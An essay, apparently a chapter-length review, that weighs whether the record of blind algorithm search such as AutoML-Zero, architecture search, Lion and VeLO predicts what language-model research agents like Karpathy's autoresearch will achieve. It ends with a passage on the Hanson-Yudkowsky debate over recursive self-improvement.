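# Does the record of blind algorithm search predict what AI research agents will achieve?

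## Blind search, research agents and the dispute over comparing them

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, automates choices that machine learning researchers would otherwise make by hand, including the settings of a training run, the structure of a neural network and, occasionally, the whole learning algorithm. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes the field's aim as using computer time instead of human research time. From about 2016, its best-known branch, neural architecture search, looked for better network designs, often by random variation and evolution, with modest results. Language models have since taken over much of the work of suggesting what to try. The most ambitious new systems, research agents, choose hypotheses, design and run experiments, and interpret the results themselves. People in the field disagree about whether the record of earlier search methods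 is any guide to what these agents will achieve.

The disagreement became public in March 2026. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, had released autoresearch, a small program in which an AI coding agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and keeps the edits that improve it. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, a Fortune article, that some critics said Karpathy had done little more than rediscover part of AutoML, which researchers at Google, Microsoft and other laboratories had used for years. Karpathy replied that the neural architecture search of those years was "totally useless by comparison", because his system used a language model that could write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet.

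A more detailed version of the argument ran on the forum Hacker News, under a link that hopechong (2026) posted as *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch*. One commenter felt that most of the trend was "reinventing hyper-parameter tuning". (Hyperparameters are settings chosen before a network starts training, such as the learning rate or batch size.) Karpathy called this wrong and short-sighted, but conceded that without more specific instructions the agent seemed to default to something like tuning; he had briefly considered the name "autotune". Another commenter, janalsncm, agreed that the agent could in theory come up with novel techniques, but objected that ordinary tuning software, properly set up, would have found most of its actual changes much faster. Karpathy cited as a counterexample a later round in which the agent wrote new architectural components, some of which helped. He had told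 it to draw inspiration from an existing project, so the example is better evidence that an agent can carry over ideas from human work than that it can originate them.

Karpathy and his critics disagree partly because they were describing different parts of the same system. The critics were describing the loop, which is indeed old, while Karpathy was describing where the suggestions inside it come from.

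### The loop

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) writes the loop in a form that covers nearly every method in the dispute. Before step t, the system has a history Hₜ₋₁ of every candidate c tried so far and its score y. The search policy π turns this history into probabilities over what to try next, and the system draws a new candidate cₜ from π(c | Hₜ₋₁). It tests the candidate and gets a score yₜ = f(cₜ) + ε, where f(cₜ) is the candidate's true quality and ε is noise from training. It then adds the candidate and its score to the history and starts again.

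A search system has four parts. The search space is the set of candidates the system can produce. The proposal step generates a new candidate, and the evaluator scores it, usually by a training run. Selection determines which candidates to build on, and Li's notation includes this step in π.

Search spaces differ enormously. Li's covers models that detect collisions in dashcam video, with 6 image or video encoders, 5 ways of processing the sequence over time, 4 ways of pooling the result, 3 loss functions and 300 combinations of training settings. These multiply to 108,000 configurations, not counting continuous settings. In autoresearch the agent may rewrite anything in one training file. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) treats this as the main break with classical AutoML, since a system that edits arbitrary code can change the search space as it goes. But the instructions in Karpathy (2026),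 *autoresearch*, limit this freedom by putting data preparation and evaluation in a second file that the agent must not touch, fixing every run at five minutes and naming a single metric. Upadhyaya's essay *Karpathy and the New Empiricist* defends the distinction between autoresearch and AutoML but makes the same point, that Karpathy designed the system for running experiments and the agent ran them.

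AutoML-Zero, the system of Real and colleagues, makes the loop easy to follow because its candidates are tiny programs. Each has three parts. Setup runs once and fills a small memory with starting values, Predict turns an example into an answer, and Learn adjusts the memory once the correct answer is available. The programs are built from a set of 65 mathematical operations that students typically learn by the end of high school. To score a program, the evaluator alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, then runs Predict alone on held-back examples and measures the error.

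Take a population of five such programs. One cycle goes like this:

1. The system deletes the oldest program.
2. It picks three programs at random and chooses the best scorer among them as the parent.
3. It copies the parent.
4. It mutates the copy and adds this child to the population.

Real and colleagues illustrate mutation with a parent program that has four instructions in three parts. Setup stores the number 0.5. Predict multiplies a matrix by a number. Learn stores the difference between the correct answer and the program's prediction, and then the absolute value of the prediction. None of the four instructions writes to the memory cell from which the evaluator reads the prediction, so the program's answers don't depend on its inputs. A programmer would quickly see what sort of line is missing, but mutation chooses at random among three moves: insert or remove an instruction, randomize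 one of the three parts entirely, or change one argument of an instruction. In the illustration, the first move adds a line that computes a sine and the last changes which number multiplies the matrix, and neither fixes the fault. The evaluator still scores the child, and if the score is poor, the child will probably leave no offspring before the search removes it for age.

Such a procedure needs a vast number of tests, so each test must take very little computation. Real and colleagues tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core, partly by compressing images of 3,072 numbers down to between 8 and 256. The compressed task is a proxy, a quick test used in place of the result one cares about. Architecture search relies on proxies for the same reason. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) notes that training every candidate in full is the simplest way to score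 it, but takes so much computation that it limits how many candidates a search can explore. Autoresearch also uses a proxy, its five-minute run. On the Hacker News thread, a commenter, herf, warned that an edit might speed up the first five minutes but leave the model stuck at a worse level later. Another, gwern, agreed and suggested extrapolating learning curves and occasionally giving old candidates longer runs.

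Where no good proxy exists, a search runs into a compute bottleneck, meaning that progress is limited because most of the resources go to running experiments rather than thinking of them. Language models do not remove this bottleneck. *TREX* (2026), which describes an agent for fine-tuning language models, argues that evolutionary search agents must sample so many candidates that they are practically unable to handle a task that takes as much compute as fine-tuning.

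### From blind to informed proposals

Methods differ most in what knowledge enters the proposal step. In random search, none does, because the policy π ignores the history and no result affects a later proposal. *Automated Architecture Design for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a thesis, calls such methods non-adaptive. The search benefits only from knowledge that people built into the search space beforehand, which can be a great deal. Real and colleagues remark that designers of earlier AutoML spaces had packed them so densely with good solutions that sophisticated methods often beat random search only marginally. In the sparse space that Real and colleagues built, random search found one acceptable program in ten million even for simple linear regression. A search's hit rate is the share of its proposals that are real improvements, and much of the later argument depends on it.

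Evolution adds knowledge of which candidates have scored well, and uses it to choose parents but not to decide how to change them. People often call evolution blind without separating these two steps. The psychologist Donald Campbell's 1960 theory of creativity has the more careful phrase "blind variation and selective retention", which Heylighen (1993), in *The Principle of Selective Retention*, treats as a summary of separate principles. Selection in AutoML-Zero is not blind, because it uses measured performance. For linear regression, it made evolution five times as efficient as random search. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes any idea by its initial probability of arising, its final usefulness and any prior knowledge of that usefulness. On those terms, a proposal is blind to the extent that prior knowledge of its value does not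 affect its chance of arising. Blind search therefore means search that generates new candidates by random variation, with no model of why a change should help, though it may use test results to select among them.

Classical search methods do use past results to decide what to try next. The tree-structured Parzen estimator, or TPE, estimates how densely good and bad past trials lie across the search space and favours regions where the good ones predominate. CMA-ES keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the settings, with a centre, a width and a table of how the settings vary together, and moves and reshapes it after each batch of results. Both start without prior knowledge of the problem, and CMA-ES treats a learning rate like any other number. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as learning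 the landscape of a problem while lacking domain knowledge.

Gradient-based meta-learning uses calculus to improve a learning procedure. Researchers write the optimizer (the rule that updates a network's weights) as a formula or small network with adjustable coefficients, use it to train a network, and compute how the resulting error would change if each coefficient moved slightly. They then shift all the coefficients in the direction that lowers the error. Exact local information about what should help therefore guides every change, so the method is not strictly blind. People in the debate still count its record with that of blind search, with some reason, because this information is purely numerical and includes nothing from the research literature. The resulting optimizers are also often opaque, and Real and colleagues describe them as sets of coefficients, or networks, that perform well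 but are hard to interpret.

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) kept the evolutionary loop but replaced random mutation with a language model. Other researchers had trained the model on edits that programmers made to files on the code-sharing site GitHub, each paired with a short message explaining the change. In a small experiment, Lehman and colleagues took a correct function for computing the parity of four bits, which is the remainder when their sum is divided by two. They introduced up to five bugs, consisting of four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor, and measured how often a single mutation fixed them all. Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with all five it failed in all 100,000 trials. The language model could fix all five at once. The task favours the model, since parity is a standard exercise and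 programmers correct bugs of this kind every day. Lehman and colleagues expected random mutation to keep an advantage in searches for programs far outside the model's training data.

Li lists information that a language model can use and TPE cannot: design principles and rules of thumb from its training text, error messages from crashed runs, and the history of how earlier ideas developed from one another. A language model can reason, for instance, that features from a video model should work better than features from single images when the task unfolds over time. But it may also be worse at things TPE does well. Ferreira and colleagues found that the language models they tested struggled to keep track of what earlier trials had shown.

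*The Principle of Blind Variation*, a companion to Heylighen's text, argues that whenever people avoid trying things at random, they are using the retained results of earlier trial and error. A model trained on code and papers would fit that account well, because its guesses draw on what many programmers and scientists learned by trial and error. It is harder to say how much that experience helps with problems unlike the old ones.

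Research agents also take over the experimental process. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) contrasts language-model-guided search, where each candidate comes from one or a few model calls inside a fixed loop, with agents, which can inspect code, run tests they choose and revise their approach over many steps. An agent can therefore base a proposal partly on an experiment it ran only to find out why the previous one failed. According to *AgentX* (2026), an engineering agent only has to raise a given metric, while a research agent must also consider whether an idea is new, whether the evidence for it is valid and whether others could reproduce it.

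Autoresearch is close to this border and hard to classify. A coding agent does the work and can form hypotheses about what it sees, but a person has set the metric, the length of each run and the rule for keeping a change. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) classes it as a minimal demonstration that automates only the coding and experimentation stages of research. It seems fairer to count it as language-model-guided search. If so, its successes and failures are weaker evidence about full research agents than either side of the March exchange assumed.

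### Why the comparison matters

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, the set of past cases whose outcomes they use to predict a new one. Read as a forecast, the critics' remark puts research agents in the class of automated searches over machine learning designs. Karpathy's reply amounts to a claim that this is the wrong class. Some builders of agents accept the connection but don't share the pessimism. *AIRA_2* (2026), for example, presents the history from simple search heuristics to agents capable of long research projects as that of one field that has moved fast.

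Two questions follow: whether the old record predicts what research agents will do, and whether search since 2023, with language models making the proposals, has already departed from that record. If it has, that would weaken the case for using the old record to predict what agents will do, but would not refute it, because the old searches may have disappointed for several reasons at once. Random mutation wastes most of its tests, and better proposals can fix that. But even an agent with excellent ideas still has to deal with misleading proxies and experiments that need a lot of compute.

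The answers bear on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improved system is better at making the next improvement. Kahn says autoresearch drew much of its attention because it came close to this idea, but notes that the agent was adjusting a different and much smaller model than itself. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They argue that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement, because the gains must also make the system better at producing further gains.

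Older AutoML mostly lacked that connection. When evolution found a better image classifier, the next mutation was as random as the one before. A language model that helps to train a better language model may get better proposals as a result, and if poor proposals held the old searches back, the gains could compound. If the searches were instead limited by the computing that experiments need, better ideas would mostly have to wait for the same computers. Karpathy leans towards the first view, at least where results are easy to measure. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he thinks researchers should remove themselves from the process in those areas. Yet his plan for the large laboratories, as Kahn reports it, is to have swarms of agents tune small models and test the most promising ideas at larger and larger scales. That plan works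 only as well as results on small models predict results on large ones, and each larger test needs more computing than the last.

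## What blind search achieved and what held it back

Long before language models could write useful code, people hoped that automated search would lead to self-improving AI. In May 2017 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented AutoML as neural networks designing neural networks. He said he hoped that within three to five years hundreds of thousands of developers would be able to design networks for their own needs, which at the time only a few people with doctorates could do. Press coverage often went further and treated the work as a step toward AI that builds better AI.

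The next eight years produced several useful discoveries and one impressive one, but no such takeoff. The reasons for this matter more than the number of discoveries for predicting what research agents will do, because the record is a guide only if the same causes still apply.

### Rare solutions and tiny tests

AutoML-Zero is the purest case of blind search because Real and colleagues gave it almost no machine learning knowledge. The 65 operations it could use did not include derivatives, so the evolving programs had to build any method of computing gradients from simpler mathematics.

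They began by measuring how rare good programs are. For each task, they generated programs at random and calculated the fraction that had a lower error than a hand-designed reference. The tasks were trivial, and in one the correct answer was a fixed weighted sum of eight random inputs, but good programs could still be as rare as one in 10¹². At that rate, a single processor core testing 10,000 programs per second would need about three years to find one.

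That figure probably understates the difficulty. To make the measurements feasible, Real and colleagues allowed only the operations that a known solution needs, and fixed the length of each part of the program to match. In the weighted-sum task, for example, Learn had exactly four instructions because gradient descent needs four there. Good programs are presumably rarer with the full list of operations and no fixed lengths.

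Evolution's lead over random search grew as the tasks got harder. On data from "teacher" networks, which include a nonlinear step, random search found nothing. When Real and colleagues scored programs on a single teacher, evolution found a program with that teacher's weights written in as constants. With 100 different teachers, memorizing no longer worked, and evolution found a program that learned the weights. Its Learn part computed the error and passed it back through both layers of the network to adjust them, which is backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. But the search had a large hint, because it could use only operations that occur in such a network.

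The main experiment removed most of the hints. Programs started empty, and Predict and Learn could each use 58 operations. The task was to tell apart two kinds of object in very small photographs. Each run used 10,000 processes, generally for five days, or about 137 years of processor time. To save computation, Real and colleagues ran each new program for 10 training and 10 validation steps and turned the 20 predictions into a fingerprint, so that they could reuse the score of any earlier program with the same fingerprint. They also stopped training any program whose accuracy fell below the 75th percentile of the population.

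In 13 of 20 experiments, the search produced a program that beat a two-layer neural network on pairs of objects not used in the search. The best program reached 84.06% accuracy on full-size images, against 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for a simple linear method. The comparison was fair because Real and colleagues used as much computing to tune the other two methods as to discover and tune the best program. That program also led on three other image datasets, by 0.4 to 3 percentage points.

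Its advantage came from four techniques that researchers already knew: adding noise to the input, multiplying inputs with each other, rescaling gradients to a fixed length, and averaging weights during training. Averaging mattered most, and removing it lowered performance by about four points. The program averaged in an ingenious way, swapping in the sum of all the weights it had held so far at the end of Predict and swapping the current weights back at the start of Learn. Because Learn never runs during testing, the summed weights then stayed in place.

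Further experiments showed that evolution could adapt an algorithm to its circumstances. When training time was short, all 30 runs developed a learning rate that shrinks during training, compared with 3 of 30 runs with more time. Shrinking the learning rate is also standard practice. The closest thing to a new idea came from tasks with ten kinds of object, where 24 of 30 runs derived the learning rate from the average of the weights, though Real and colleagues could not explain why.

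The search space and the number of tests limited these results. The search space could not express convolution or batch normalization, both crucial to the best image models of the time. It also had no loops, so the search would have had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately. The number of tests mattered too. In a simplified version of the experiment, 53% of runs with 1,000 processes beat a plain neural network, compared with 10% of runs with 100 processes and none with 10.

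The programs also needed a good deal of human work after the search. Some set their learning rate to the length of a particular vector, which happened to work well on the miniature tasks but worked badly on larger images. Real and colleagues had to find such lines of code by hand and replace each with a number they could tune.

### When the search space does the work

Most architecture search started with a search space that already contained a lot of human knowledge. The search assembled a small block, or cell, from components that people had found useful, then repeated the cell in a fixed template to make a network.

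*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) describes a typical search space for language models. A cell has eight nodes, each of which takes input from one earlier node and applies one of four standard functions. That allows about 2.6 billion possible cells. The first search methods trained every candidate in full and needed thousands of GPU-days to get a good result. Later methods, such as ENAS and DARTS, cut this to a few GPU-days by sharing one set of weights among all candidates.

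Li and Talwalkar tested how much the clever search methods improved on random search. They drew cells at random, trained each for a short time, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated. In two GPU-days they tried just over 300 cells. The best one reached a perplexity of 56.4 on a standard language benchmark, compared with a published figure of 56.3 for ENAS. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. In image classification, random search had an error rate of 2.85% and ENAS 2.89%.

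DARTS did somewhat better on language, at 55.7. Random search that also used shared weights reached 55.5, but a repeat with different random seeds gave 56.5, so differences of this size mean little. Earlier papers had made random search look much weaker because they tested so few random architectures. The ENAS paper tested one, and the DARTS paper tested eight on the language task.

This result supports the remark by Real and colleagues about densely packed search spaces. If about 300 random draws can match a leading method, good cells are probably not much rarer than one in a few hundred. The people who designed the space contributed more to the result than the search did, and their design also limited what any search could find. The best language model in Li and Talwalkar's comparison, with a perplexity of 54.4, was designed by hand. Its advantage came partly from a different output layer,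 which would probably have helped the searched cells too.

The same experiments show that short training runs can lead a search to pick the worse design. After 300 passes through the data, one randomly found cell was slightly ahead of the DARTS cell, with a validation perplexity of 63.9 against 64.0. After 3,600 passes it was behind, at 58.8 against 58.2. The field's published results were also hard to check. Li and Talwalkar looked at 12 papers from leading conferences and could not exactly reproduce any of them.

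### Gains that shrank on re-testing

The search for better optimizers had a more ambitious target, since a better optimizer could speed up the training of almost any network. The best-known optimizer found this way is Lion. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) found it by evolving short programs made from 45 mathematical functions, with mutations much like those of AutoML-Zero. Every program in the first population was a copy of AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, rather than an empty program.

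They had good reason for this. When they tried two million random programs on a task that needed little compute, the best was still clearly worse than AdamW. They also could not test programs as fast as AutoML-Zero did, because testing each one meant training a small network for up to 20 minutes on a specialized chip. One search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but tested only 20,000 to 30,000, since most of the rest duplicated earlier ones. The project took about 3,000 chip-days.

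After people had simplified the winning program by hand, three lines remained:

- u = sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g)
- w ← w − η(u + λw)
- m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here w is a weight, g its current gradient and m a running average of past gradients. The learning rate is η, and λ controls how strongly weights shrink toward zero. AdamW adjusts the size of each step using a second running average, of squared gradients. Lion saves memory by discarding that average. It uses only the sign of u, so every weight moves by the same amount apart from the shrinkage term.

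An earlier hand-designed method, signSGD, had already used signs. The new element was the pair of mixing factors, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99. Replacing the pair with a single factor lowered a small vision model's accuracy from 79.5% to about 78.2%. So blind variation found something new and useful, but it was close to an algorithm that people had supplied.

The difficult part was finding programs whose gains on small tasks carried over to large ones. Chen and colleagues' target networks could take over 10,000 times as much work to train as the test tasks. They checked promising programs on larger tasks during the search, and in half of 50 runs the programs stopped improving on the larger tasks early, while their scores on the small tasks kept rising. To address this, they tested programs in stages, and a program that beat AdamW on a task ten times larger than the small ones moved on to a task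 a hundred times larger.

Lion matched AdamW's accuracy on one large image dataset with as little as a fifth of the computing, and Google adopted it in a system for search advertising. Chen and colleagues also found that Lion trained language models up to twice as fast on small text datasets. But when they trained models of up to 7.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens (word fragments), Lion's perplexity was no better than that of the standard optimizer.

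Lion did less well in independent tests on language models. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) gave each method the same amount of computing time and let the ordinary baseline's learning rate fall to its final value. After 24 hours, a model trained with Lion scored 71.4 on a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 77.9 for the baseline. The set-up may explain part of the gap, because Lion's relative performance improves with batch size and the experiments ran on single GPUs, in one case with quite small batches.

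*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) made a more careful comparison by tuning every optimizer separately. Lion needed a weight decay (the λ above) of about 0.6, while AdamW needed about 0.1, so using the same setting for both would be unfair. With proper tuning, Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes better on models of 130 to 520 million parameters, but its disadvantage grew with model size. Overall, the evidence suggests that Lion performs roughly as well as AdamW on language and uses less memory. These re-tests did not cover vision, so the earlier results there still stand.

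Optimizers that people designed also lost much of their claimed advantage in the same tests. Many were said to give a twofold speed-up, but Wen and colleagues found that tuning a single setting of a commonly used AdamW baseline could produce the same speed-up. None of the optimizers they tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW, and the best was only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion parameters. Smaller gains on re-testing are therefore poor evidence against blind search in particular.

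People could still explore kinds of optimizers that the search could not. The fastest optimizers in those tests, such as Muon, treat a layer's weights as a matrix, while AdamW and Lion handle each weight separately. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search space lacked the functions needed to build advanced second-order methods such as Shampoo, an important forerunner of the matrix optimizers. People have since improved on Muon. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a modified version kept a speed-up of 20 to 30% at 1.2 billion parameters, and the gap widened with longer training.

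*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers for language models, credits symbolic search with producing rules that people can read and analyse, but treats their transfer to full-scale training as an open question. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used a neural network as the optimizer. They trained it by gradient-based meta-learning, estimating the gradient from random changes to the network's weights instead of computing it exactly. The resulting optimizer was not a readable rule, and it still had trouble with transfer. Training it took about 4,000 chip-months, roughly forty times as much chip time as Lion, though the chips may not be comparable.

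VeLO was faster than Adam (AdamW's predecessor) with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small tasks, and over four times faster on about half of them. But each of these tasks took under an hour on one chip. VeLO fell behind tuned baselines on models above about 500 million parameters and on training runs longer than about 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it did worse than an untuned standard optimizer.

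The amount of computing that evaluation requires explains much of this. To reduce it, Metz and colleagues trained VeLO on quick tasks more often than slow ones. Very few of its training tasks were even 5% as large as the models on which it began to fail.

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) then tested VeLO on four larger tasks from a public benchmark. Metz and colleagues had reported good results on the same benchmark, but had compared VeLO only with Adam. Rezk and colleagues added several other optimizers, all at their default settings. VeLO had the lowest training loss on one of the four tasks and was not generally faster than the others.

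VeLO also turned out to need tuning, because a user has to tell it in advance how long training will last, and the best setting varied between tasks. When Rezk and colleagues entered the full time allowance, VeLO reached the target training loss on a task with molecular graphs but not on an advertising task. When they entered three quarters of the allowance, the results were reversed. The case for using 4,000 chip-months to train VeLO was that it would save at least that much computing on new problems, and these results make that doubtful.

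### The strongest counterexample

DiscoRL is an exception to the pattern of modest results. It searches for the rule by which a reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards. In an earlier attempt, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues called it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to basic reinforcement learning concepts such as the value function, an estimate of future reward.

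Five years later a team at Google DeepMind published a much stronger result in *Nature*. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the rule scored 13.86 on the Atari video games, higher than every earlier hand-designed rule. (The score averages the middle half of the results, on a scale where a human reference player gets 1.) The search used Atari games, so the rule's success on other benchmarks is better evidence. The rule also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three sets of games that the search had not used. A second search with a wider range of environments produced a stronger rule.

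The rule was also partly new. *disco rl* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents using it make a new kind of prediction, which picks up large upcoming rewards and changes in how varied the agent's choices will be. The paper suggests that automated methods may lead the design of such algorithms in future.

DiscoRL shows that automated discovery without a language model can beat the best human designs in a field that many capable people have worked on. But it used gradient-based meta-learning, so the search was not strictly blind.

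Like DiscoRL, VeLO had numerical guidance and a flexible neural network in place of a fixed menu of parts, but it disappointed. The clearest difference is how closely the tests resembled the goal. DiscoRL learned from games, and its users want it for games and similar environments, while VeLO learned on miniature models and then had to work on large ones. Two cases cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that guided proposals are not enough when the only practical tests are poor proxies for the goal.

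### Four causes

None of these systems set off the kind of self-improvement described in the 2017 coverage, and most did not attempt it. Real and colleagues mention early work on self-improving programs and say they dropped the requirement that programs improve themselves. VeLO came closest, because its training tasks included training other learned optimizers.

Blind search fell short mostly for four reasons. It proposed candidates without knowing which were likely to work, so most of its tests went to useless ones. People had fixed the search space in advance, which made some good candidates easier to find but excluded others. Evaluating candidates took a lot of compute, so researchers had to use small proxies. Finally, some gains disappeared at larger scale or in comparison with well-tuned baselines.

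The causes are connected, because uninformed proposals force a search to rely on tiny tests, which are more likely to favour candidates that fail at full size. With better proposals, a search would need fewer tests and could make each one larger, so its results would be more likely to hold at full size. But better proposals would not make a large training run cheaper or stop a researcher from comparing a new method with a badly tuned old one.

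Only the first cause is strictly blindness. A system that can write arbitrary code also avoids much of the second. The other two have little to do with where proposals come from, and the re-tests of Muon and its rivals show that they affect human researchers too. The table gives the main cause of each shortfall, although several had more than one.

| System | Shortfall | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
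| AutoML-Zero | Needed up to 10,000 processes for days to reach techniques that people already knew | Uninformed proposals |
| AutoML-Zero | Could not produce convolution or batch normalization | Search space fixed by people |
| AutoML-Zero | Some learning rates suited only the miniature tasks | Costly evaluation, which forced the use of small proxies |
| Architecture search | Elaborate methods barely beat random search | Search space fixed by people |
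| Architecture search | Early methods took thousands of GPU-days, and shorter training misranked candidates | Costly evaluation |
| Lion | Two million random programs contained nothing as good as AdamW | Uninformed proposals |
| Lion | Could not reach advanced second-order methods | Search space fixed by people |
| Lion | Half of the runs overfitted the small test tasks early | Costly evaluation |
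| Lion | No clear speed advantage in training language models | Gains that vanished at scale and against tuned baselines |
| VeLO | Fell behind on models above about 500 million parameters | Costly evaluation, which kept its training tasks small |
| VeLO | No consistent lead in an independent test | Gains that vanished on larger, less familiar tasks |

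## When a past record can be carried over to a new method

Anyone who expects research agents to disappoint because architecture search did is taking what forecasters call the outside view. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the idea as a correction for overconfident predictions. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference article on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a team estimating how long it will take to design an academic curriculum. The team can take the inside view and base its estimate on the details of the curriculum and its own abilities, or take the outside view and predict that it will need as long as earlier teams needed for similar curricula. Those earlier teams are its reference class.

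Past outcomes are a good guide to familiar tasks. Yudkowsky's essay *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* discusses experiments in which students predicted when they would finish their work. They would have predicted better by considering only when they had finished last time, because past outcomes include the delays that a planner fails to imagine. But Yudkowsky doubts that this works when the new case differs a great deal from the old ones.

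Even a forecaster who trusts the method has to choose a reference class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, explains that the probability of an event can change with the way one classifies it. Suppose the forecaster wants to predict how much a new optimizer will speed up the training of a language model with about a billion parameters. If an automated search found the optimizer, the records of Lion and VeLO suggest no speed-up. If the optimizer treats each layer's weights as a matrix, the records of Muon and its successor suggest 10 to 30%. An optimizer could have both features. Past optimizers with both would be a closer match, but narrowing a class leaves fewer cases to count, and the record so far contains no optimizer with both.

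Hájek argues that all the main interpretations of probability have versions of the reference class problem, although many philosophers think it affects only people who define probability as a frequency. If he is right, a forecaster can't avoid it by calling a probability a personal degree of belief. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) describes statistical tools that can reduce the problem for anyone who makes many predictions at once, as an insurer does. These tools can't solve it for an individual case, such as the future of research agents.

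### Three forecasts for the same agents

Research agents propose changes, test them and keep what works, so they belong with automated searches over machine learning designs. The record of those searches suggests that agents will make occasional useful finds and many rediscoveries, and that their gains will often shrink on larger models. DiscoRL improves this forecast only slightly, because it is one strong result among several weak ones.

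Agents also do the work of junior researchers, so running a thousand of them is like hiring a thousand people for a laboratory. This comparison predicts new ideas as well as rediscoveries, since human researchers invented convolution and Muon. But it also predicts that progress will grow more slowly than the staff. Nathan Lambert's *State of play of AI progress* (2025) cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The supporting evidence is weak. Patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have declined since, but patent counts depend on law and business habits as well as inventiveness. A more direct reason to expect diminishing returns is that a thousand new researchers without new computers would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

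Tools that automated part of research offer another precedent. Eric Drexler's essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives the example of automatic differentiation, software that computes the gradients a network needs for training. Researchers used to derive and program the gradients by hand for each family of models, which was slow and error-prone, until Theano and later programs automated the work. Drexler credits this change, together with huge datasets and graphics chips, with setting off the deep learning revolution. If agents followed this precedent, some steps of research would take almost no effort, and people would attempt projects they would previously have ruled out. But Drexler chose a tool that turned out to matter, and a fair count would also include all the research software that only saved its users a little time.

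The three forecasts range from modest discoveries to a transformed field, and research agents could reasonably be placed in any of the three classes. *Model Combination and Adjustment*, an essay by Luke Muehlhauser, uses the term "reference class tennis" for the stalemate that follows when each side insists that its own class is the right one.

### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated whether past cases could be used to forecast AI before AutoML became popular. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2005) claimed that no past situation was similar enough to allow an outside view of when AI would arrive. He argued that the outside view needs cases that are close to independent draws from a single source, and that people tend to choose their analogies after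 deciding what the answer should be. Hanson objected that the article they were discussing set no such requirement. He seems right, since a student's essays are not independent draws either and the outside view still works for them. Yudkowsky's point about choosing analogies to suit the conclusion is harder to answer.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's main exchange, which took place in 2008. They debated whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, which is a larger question than whether agents will find better optimizers. But much of the debate depended on whether the speed of an old process limits the speed of a new one.

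Yudkowsky compared natural selection with human programming. Natural selection began by accident and has no foresight. It needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design. A human programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, so the pace of evolution doesn't limit how fast an intelligent designer can work.

This is correct, but it shows only that evolution's record isn't an upper limit. It doesn't predict what another process will achieve, because a process free of evolution's limits can still be slow for other reasons. The programmer's afternoon is also a favourable example, since a programmer can often work out what a piece of code will do before running it, and then check it in seconds. Machine learning researchers can rarely work out how well a new architecture will train without training it.

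Yudkowsky attributed the difference to abstraction, which lets a mind learn from a few tested designs something about the many it hasn't tested. In his imaginary dialogue, set before humans had achieved much, a sceptic argues that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without building anything complicated, and therefore never will. The sceptic is wrong despite having a long record and an obvious reference class. The example is a good warning against relying on a record alone. But Yudkowsky chose it knowing how it ended, so although it shows that such breaks from the record can happen, it is little evidence of how often they do.

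The last step concerned recursion. An AI that could redesign itself would improve the system that makes the improvements, whereas evolution produced better animals without much changing how evolution works, and science has left the human brain as it was. Yudkowsky admitted that self-improvement wouldn't always lead far, and gave the example of a compiler, which translates programs into machine code and can make them faster. If a compiler makes itself 20% faster and uses the extra speed to search for more improvements, the total gain rises to 24%, then to 24.8%, and never exceeds 25%.

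In general, if the first gain is g and each gain makes possible a further gain k times as large, the total is

g + kg + k²g + … = g / (1 − k), for k below 1.

For the compiler, g and k are both 0.2, so the sum is 0.25. If k is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. The formula is a simplification, since k is unlikely to stay constant, but it shows that the two men needed to settle how much each modification helps with the next, which matters more than whether an AI can modify itself.

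### Hanson's reply and the case of EURISKO

In his 2008 reply to Yudkowsky, *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, Hanson doubted that self-modification was so special. He argued that changes to the process of improvement have not stood out in history as much as Yudkowsky's theory implies, and that a system that can change itself may lack the wisdom to do so usefully.

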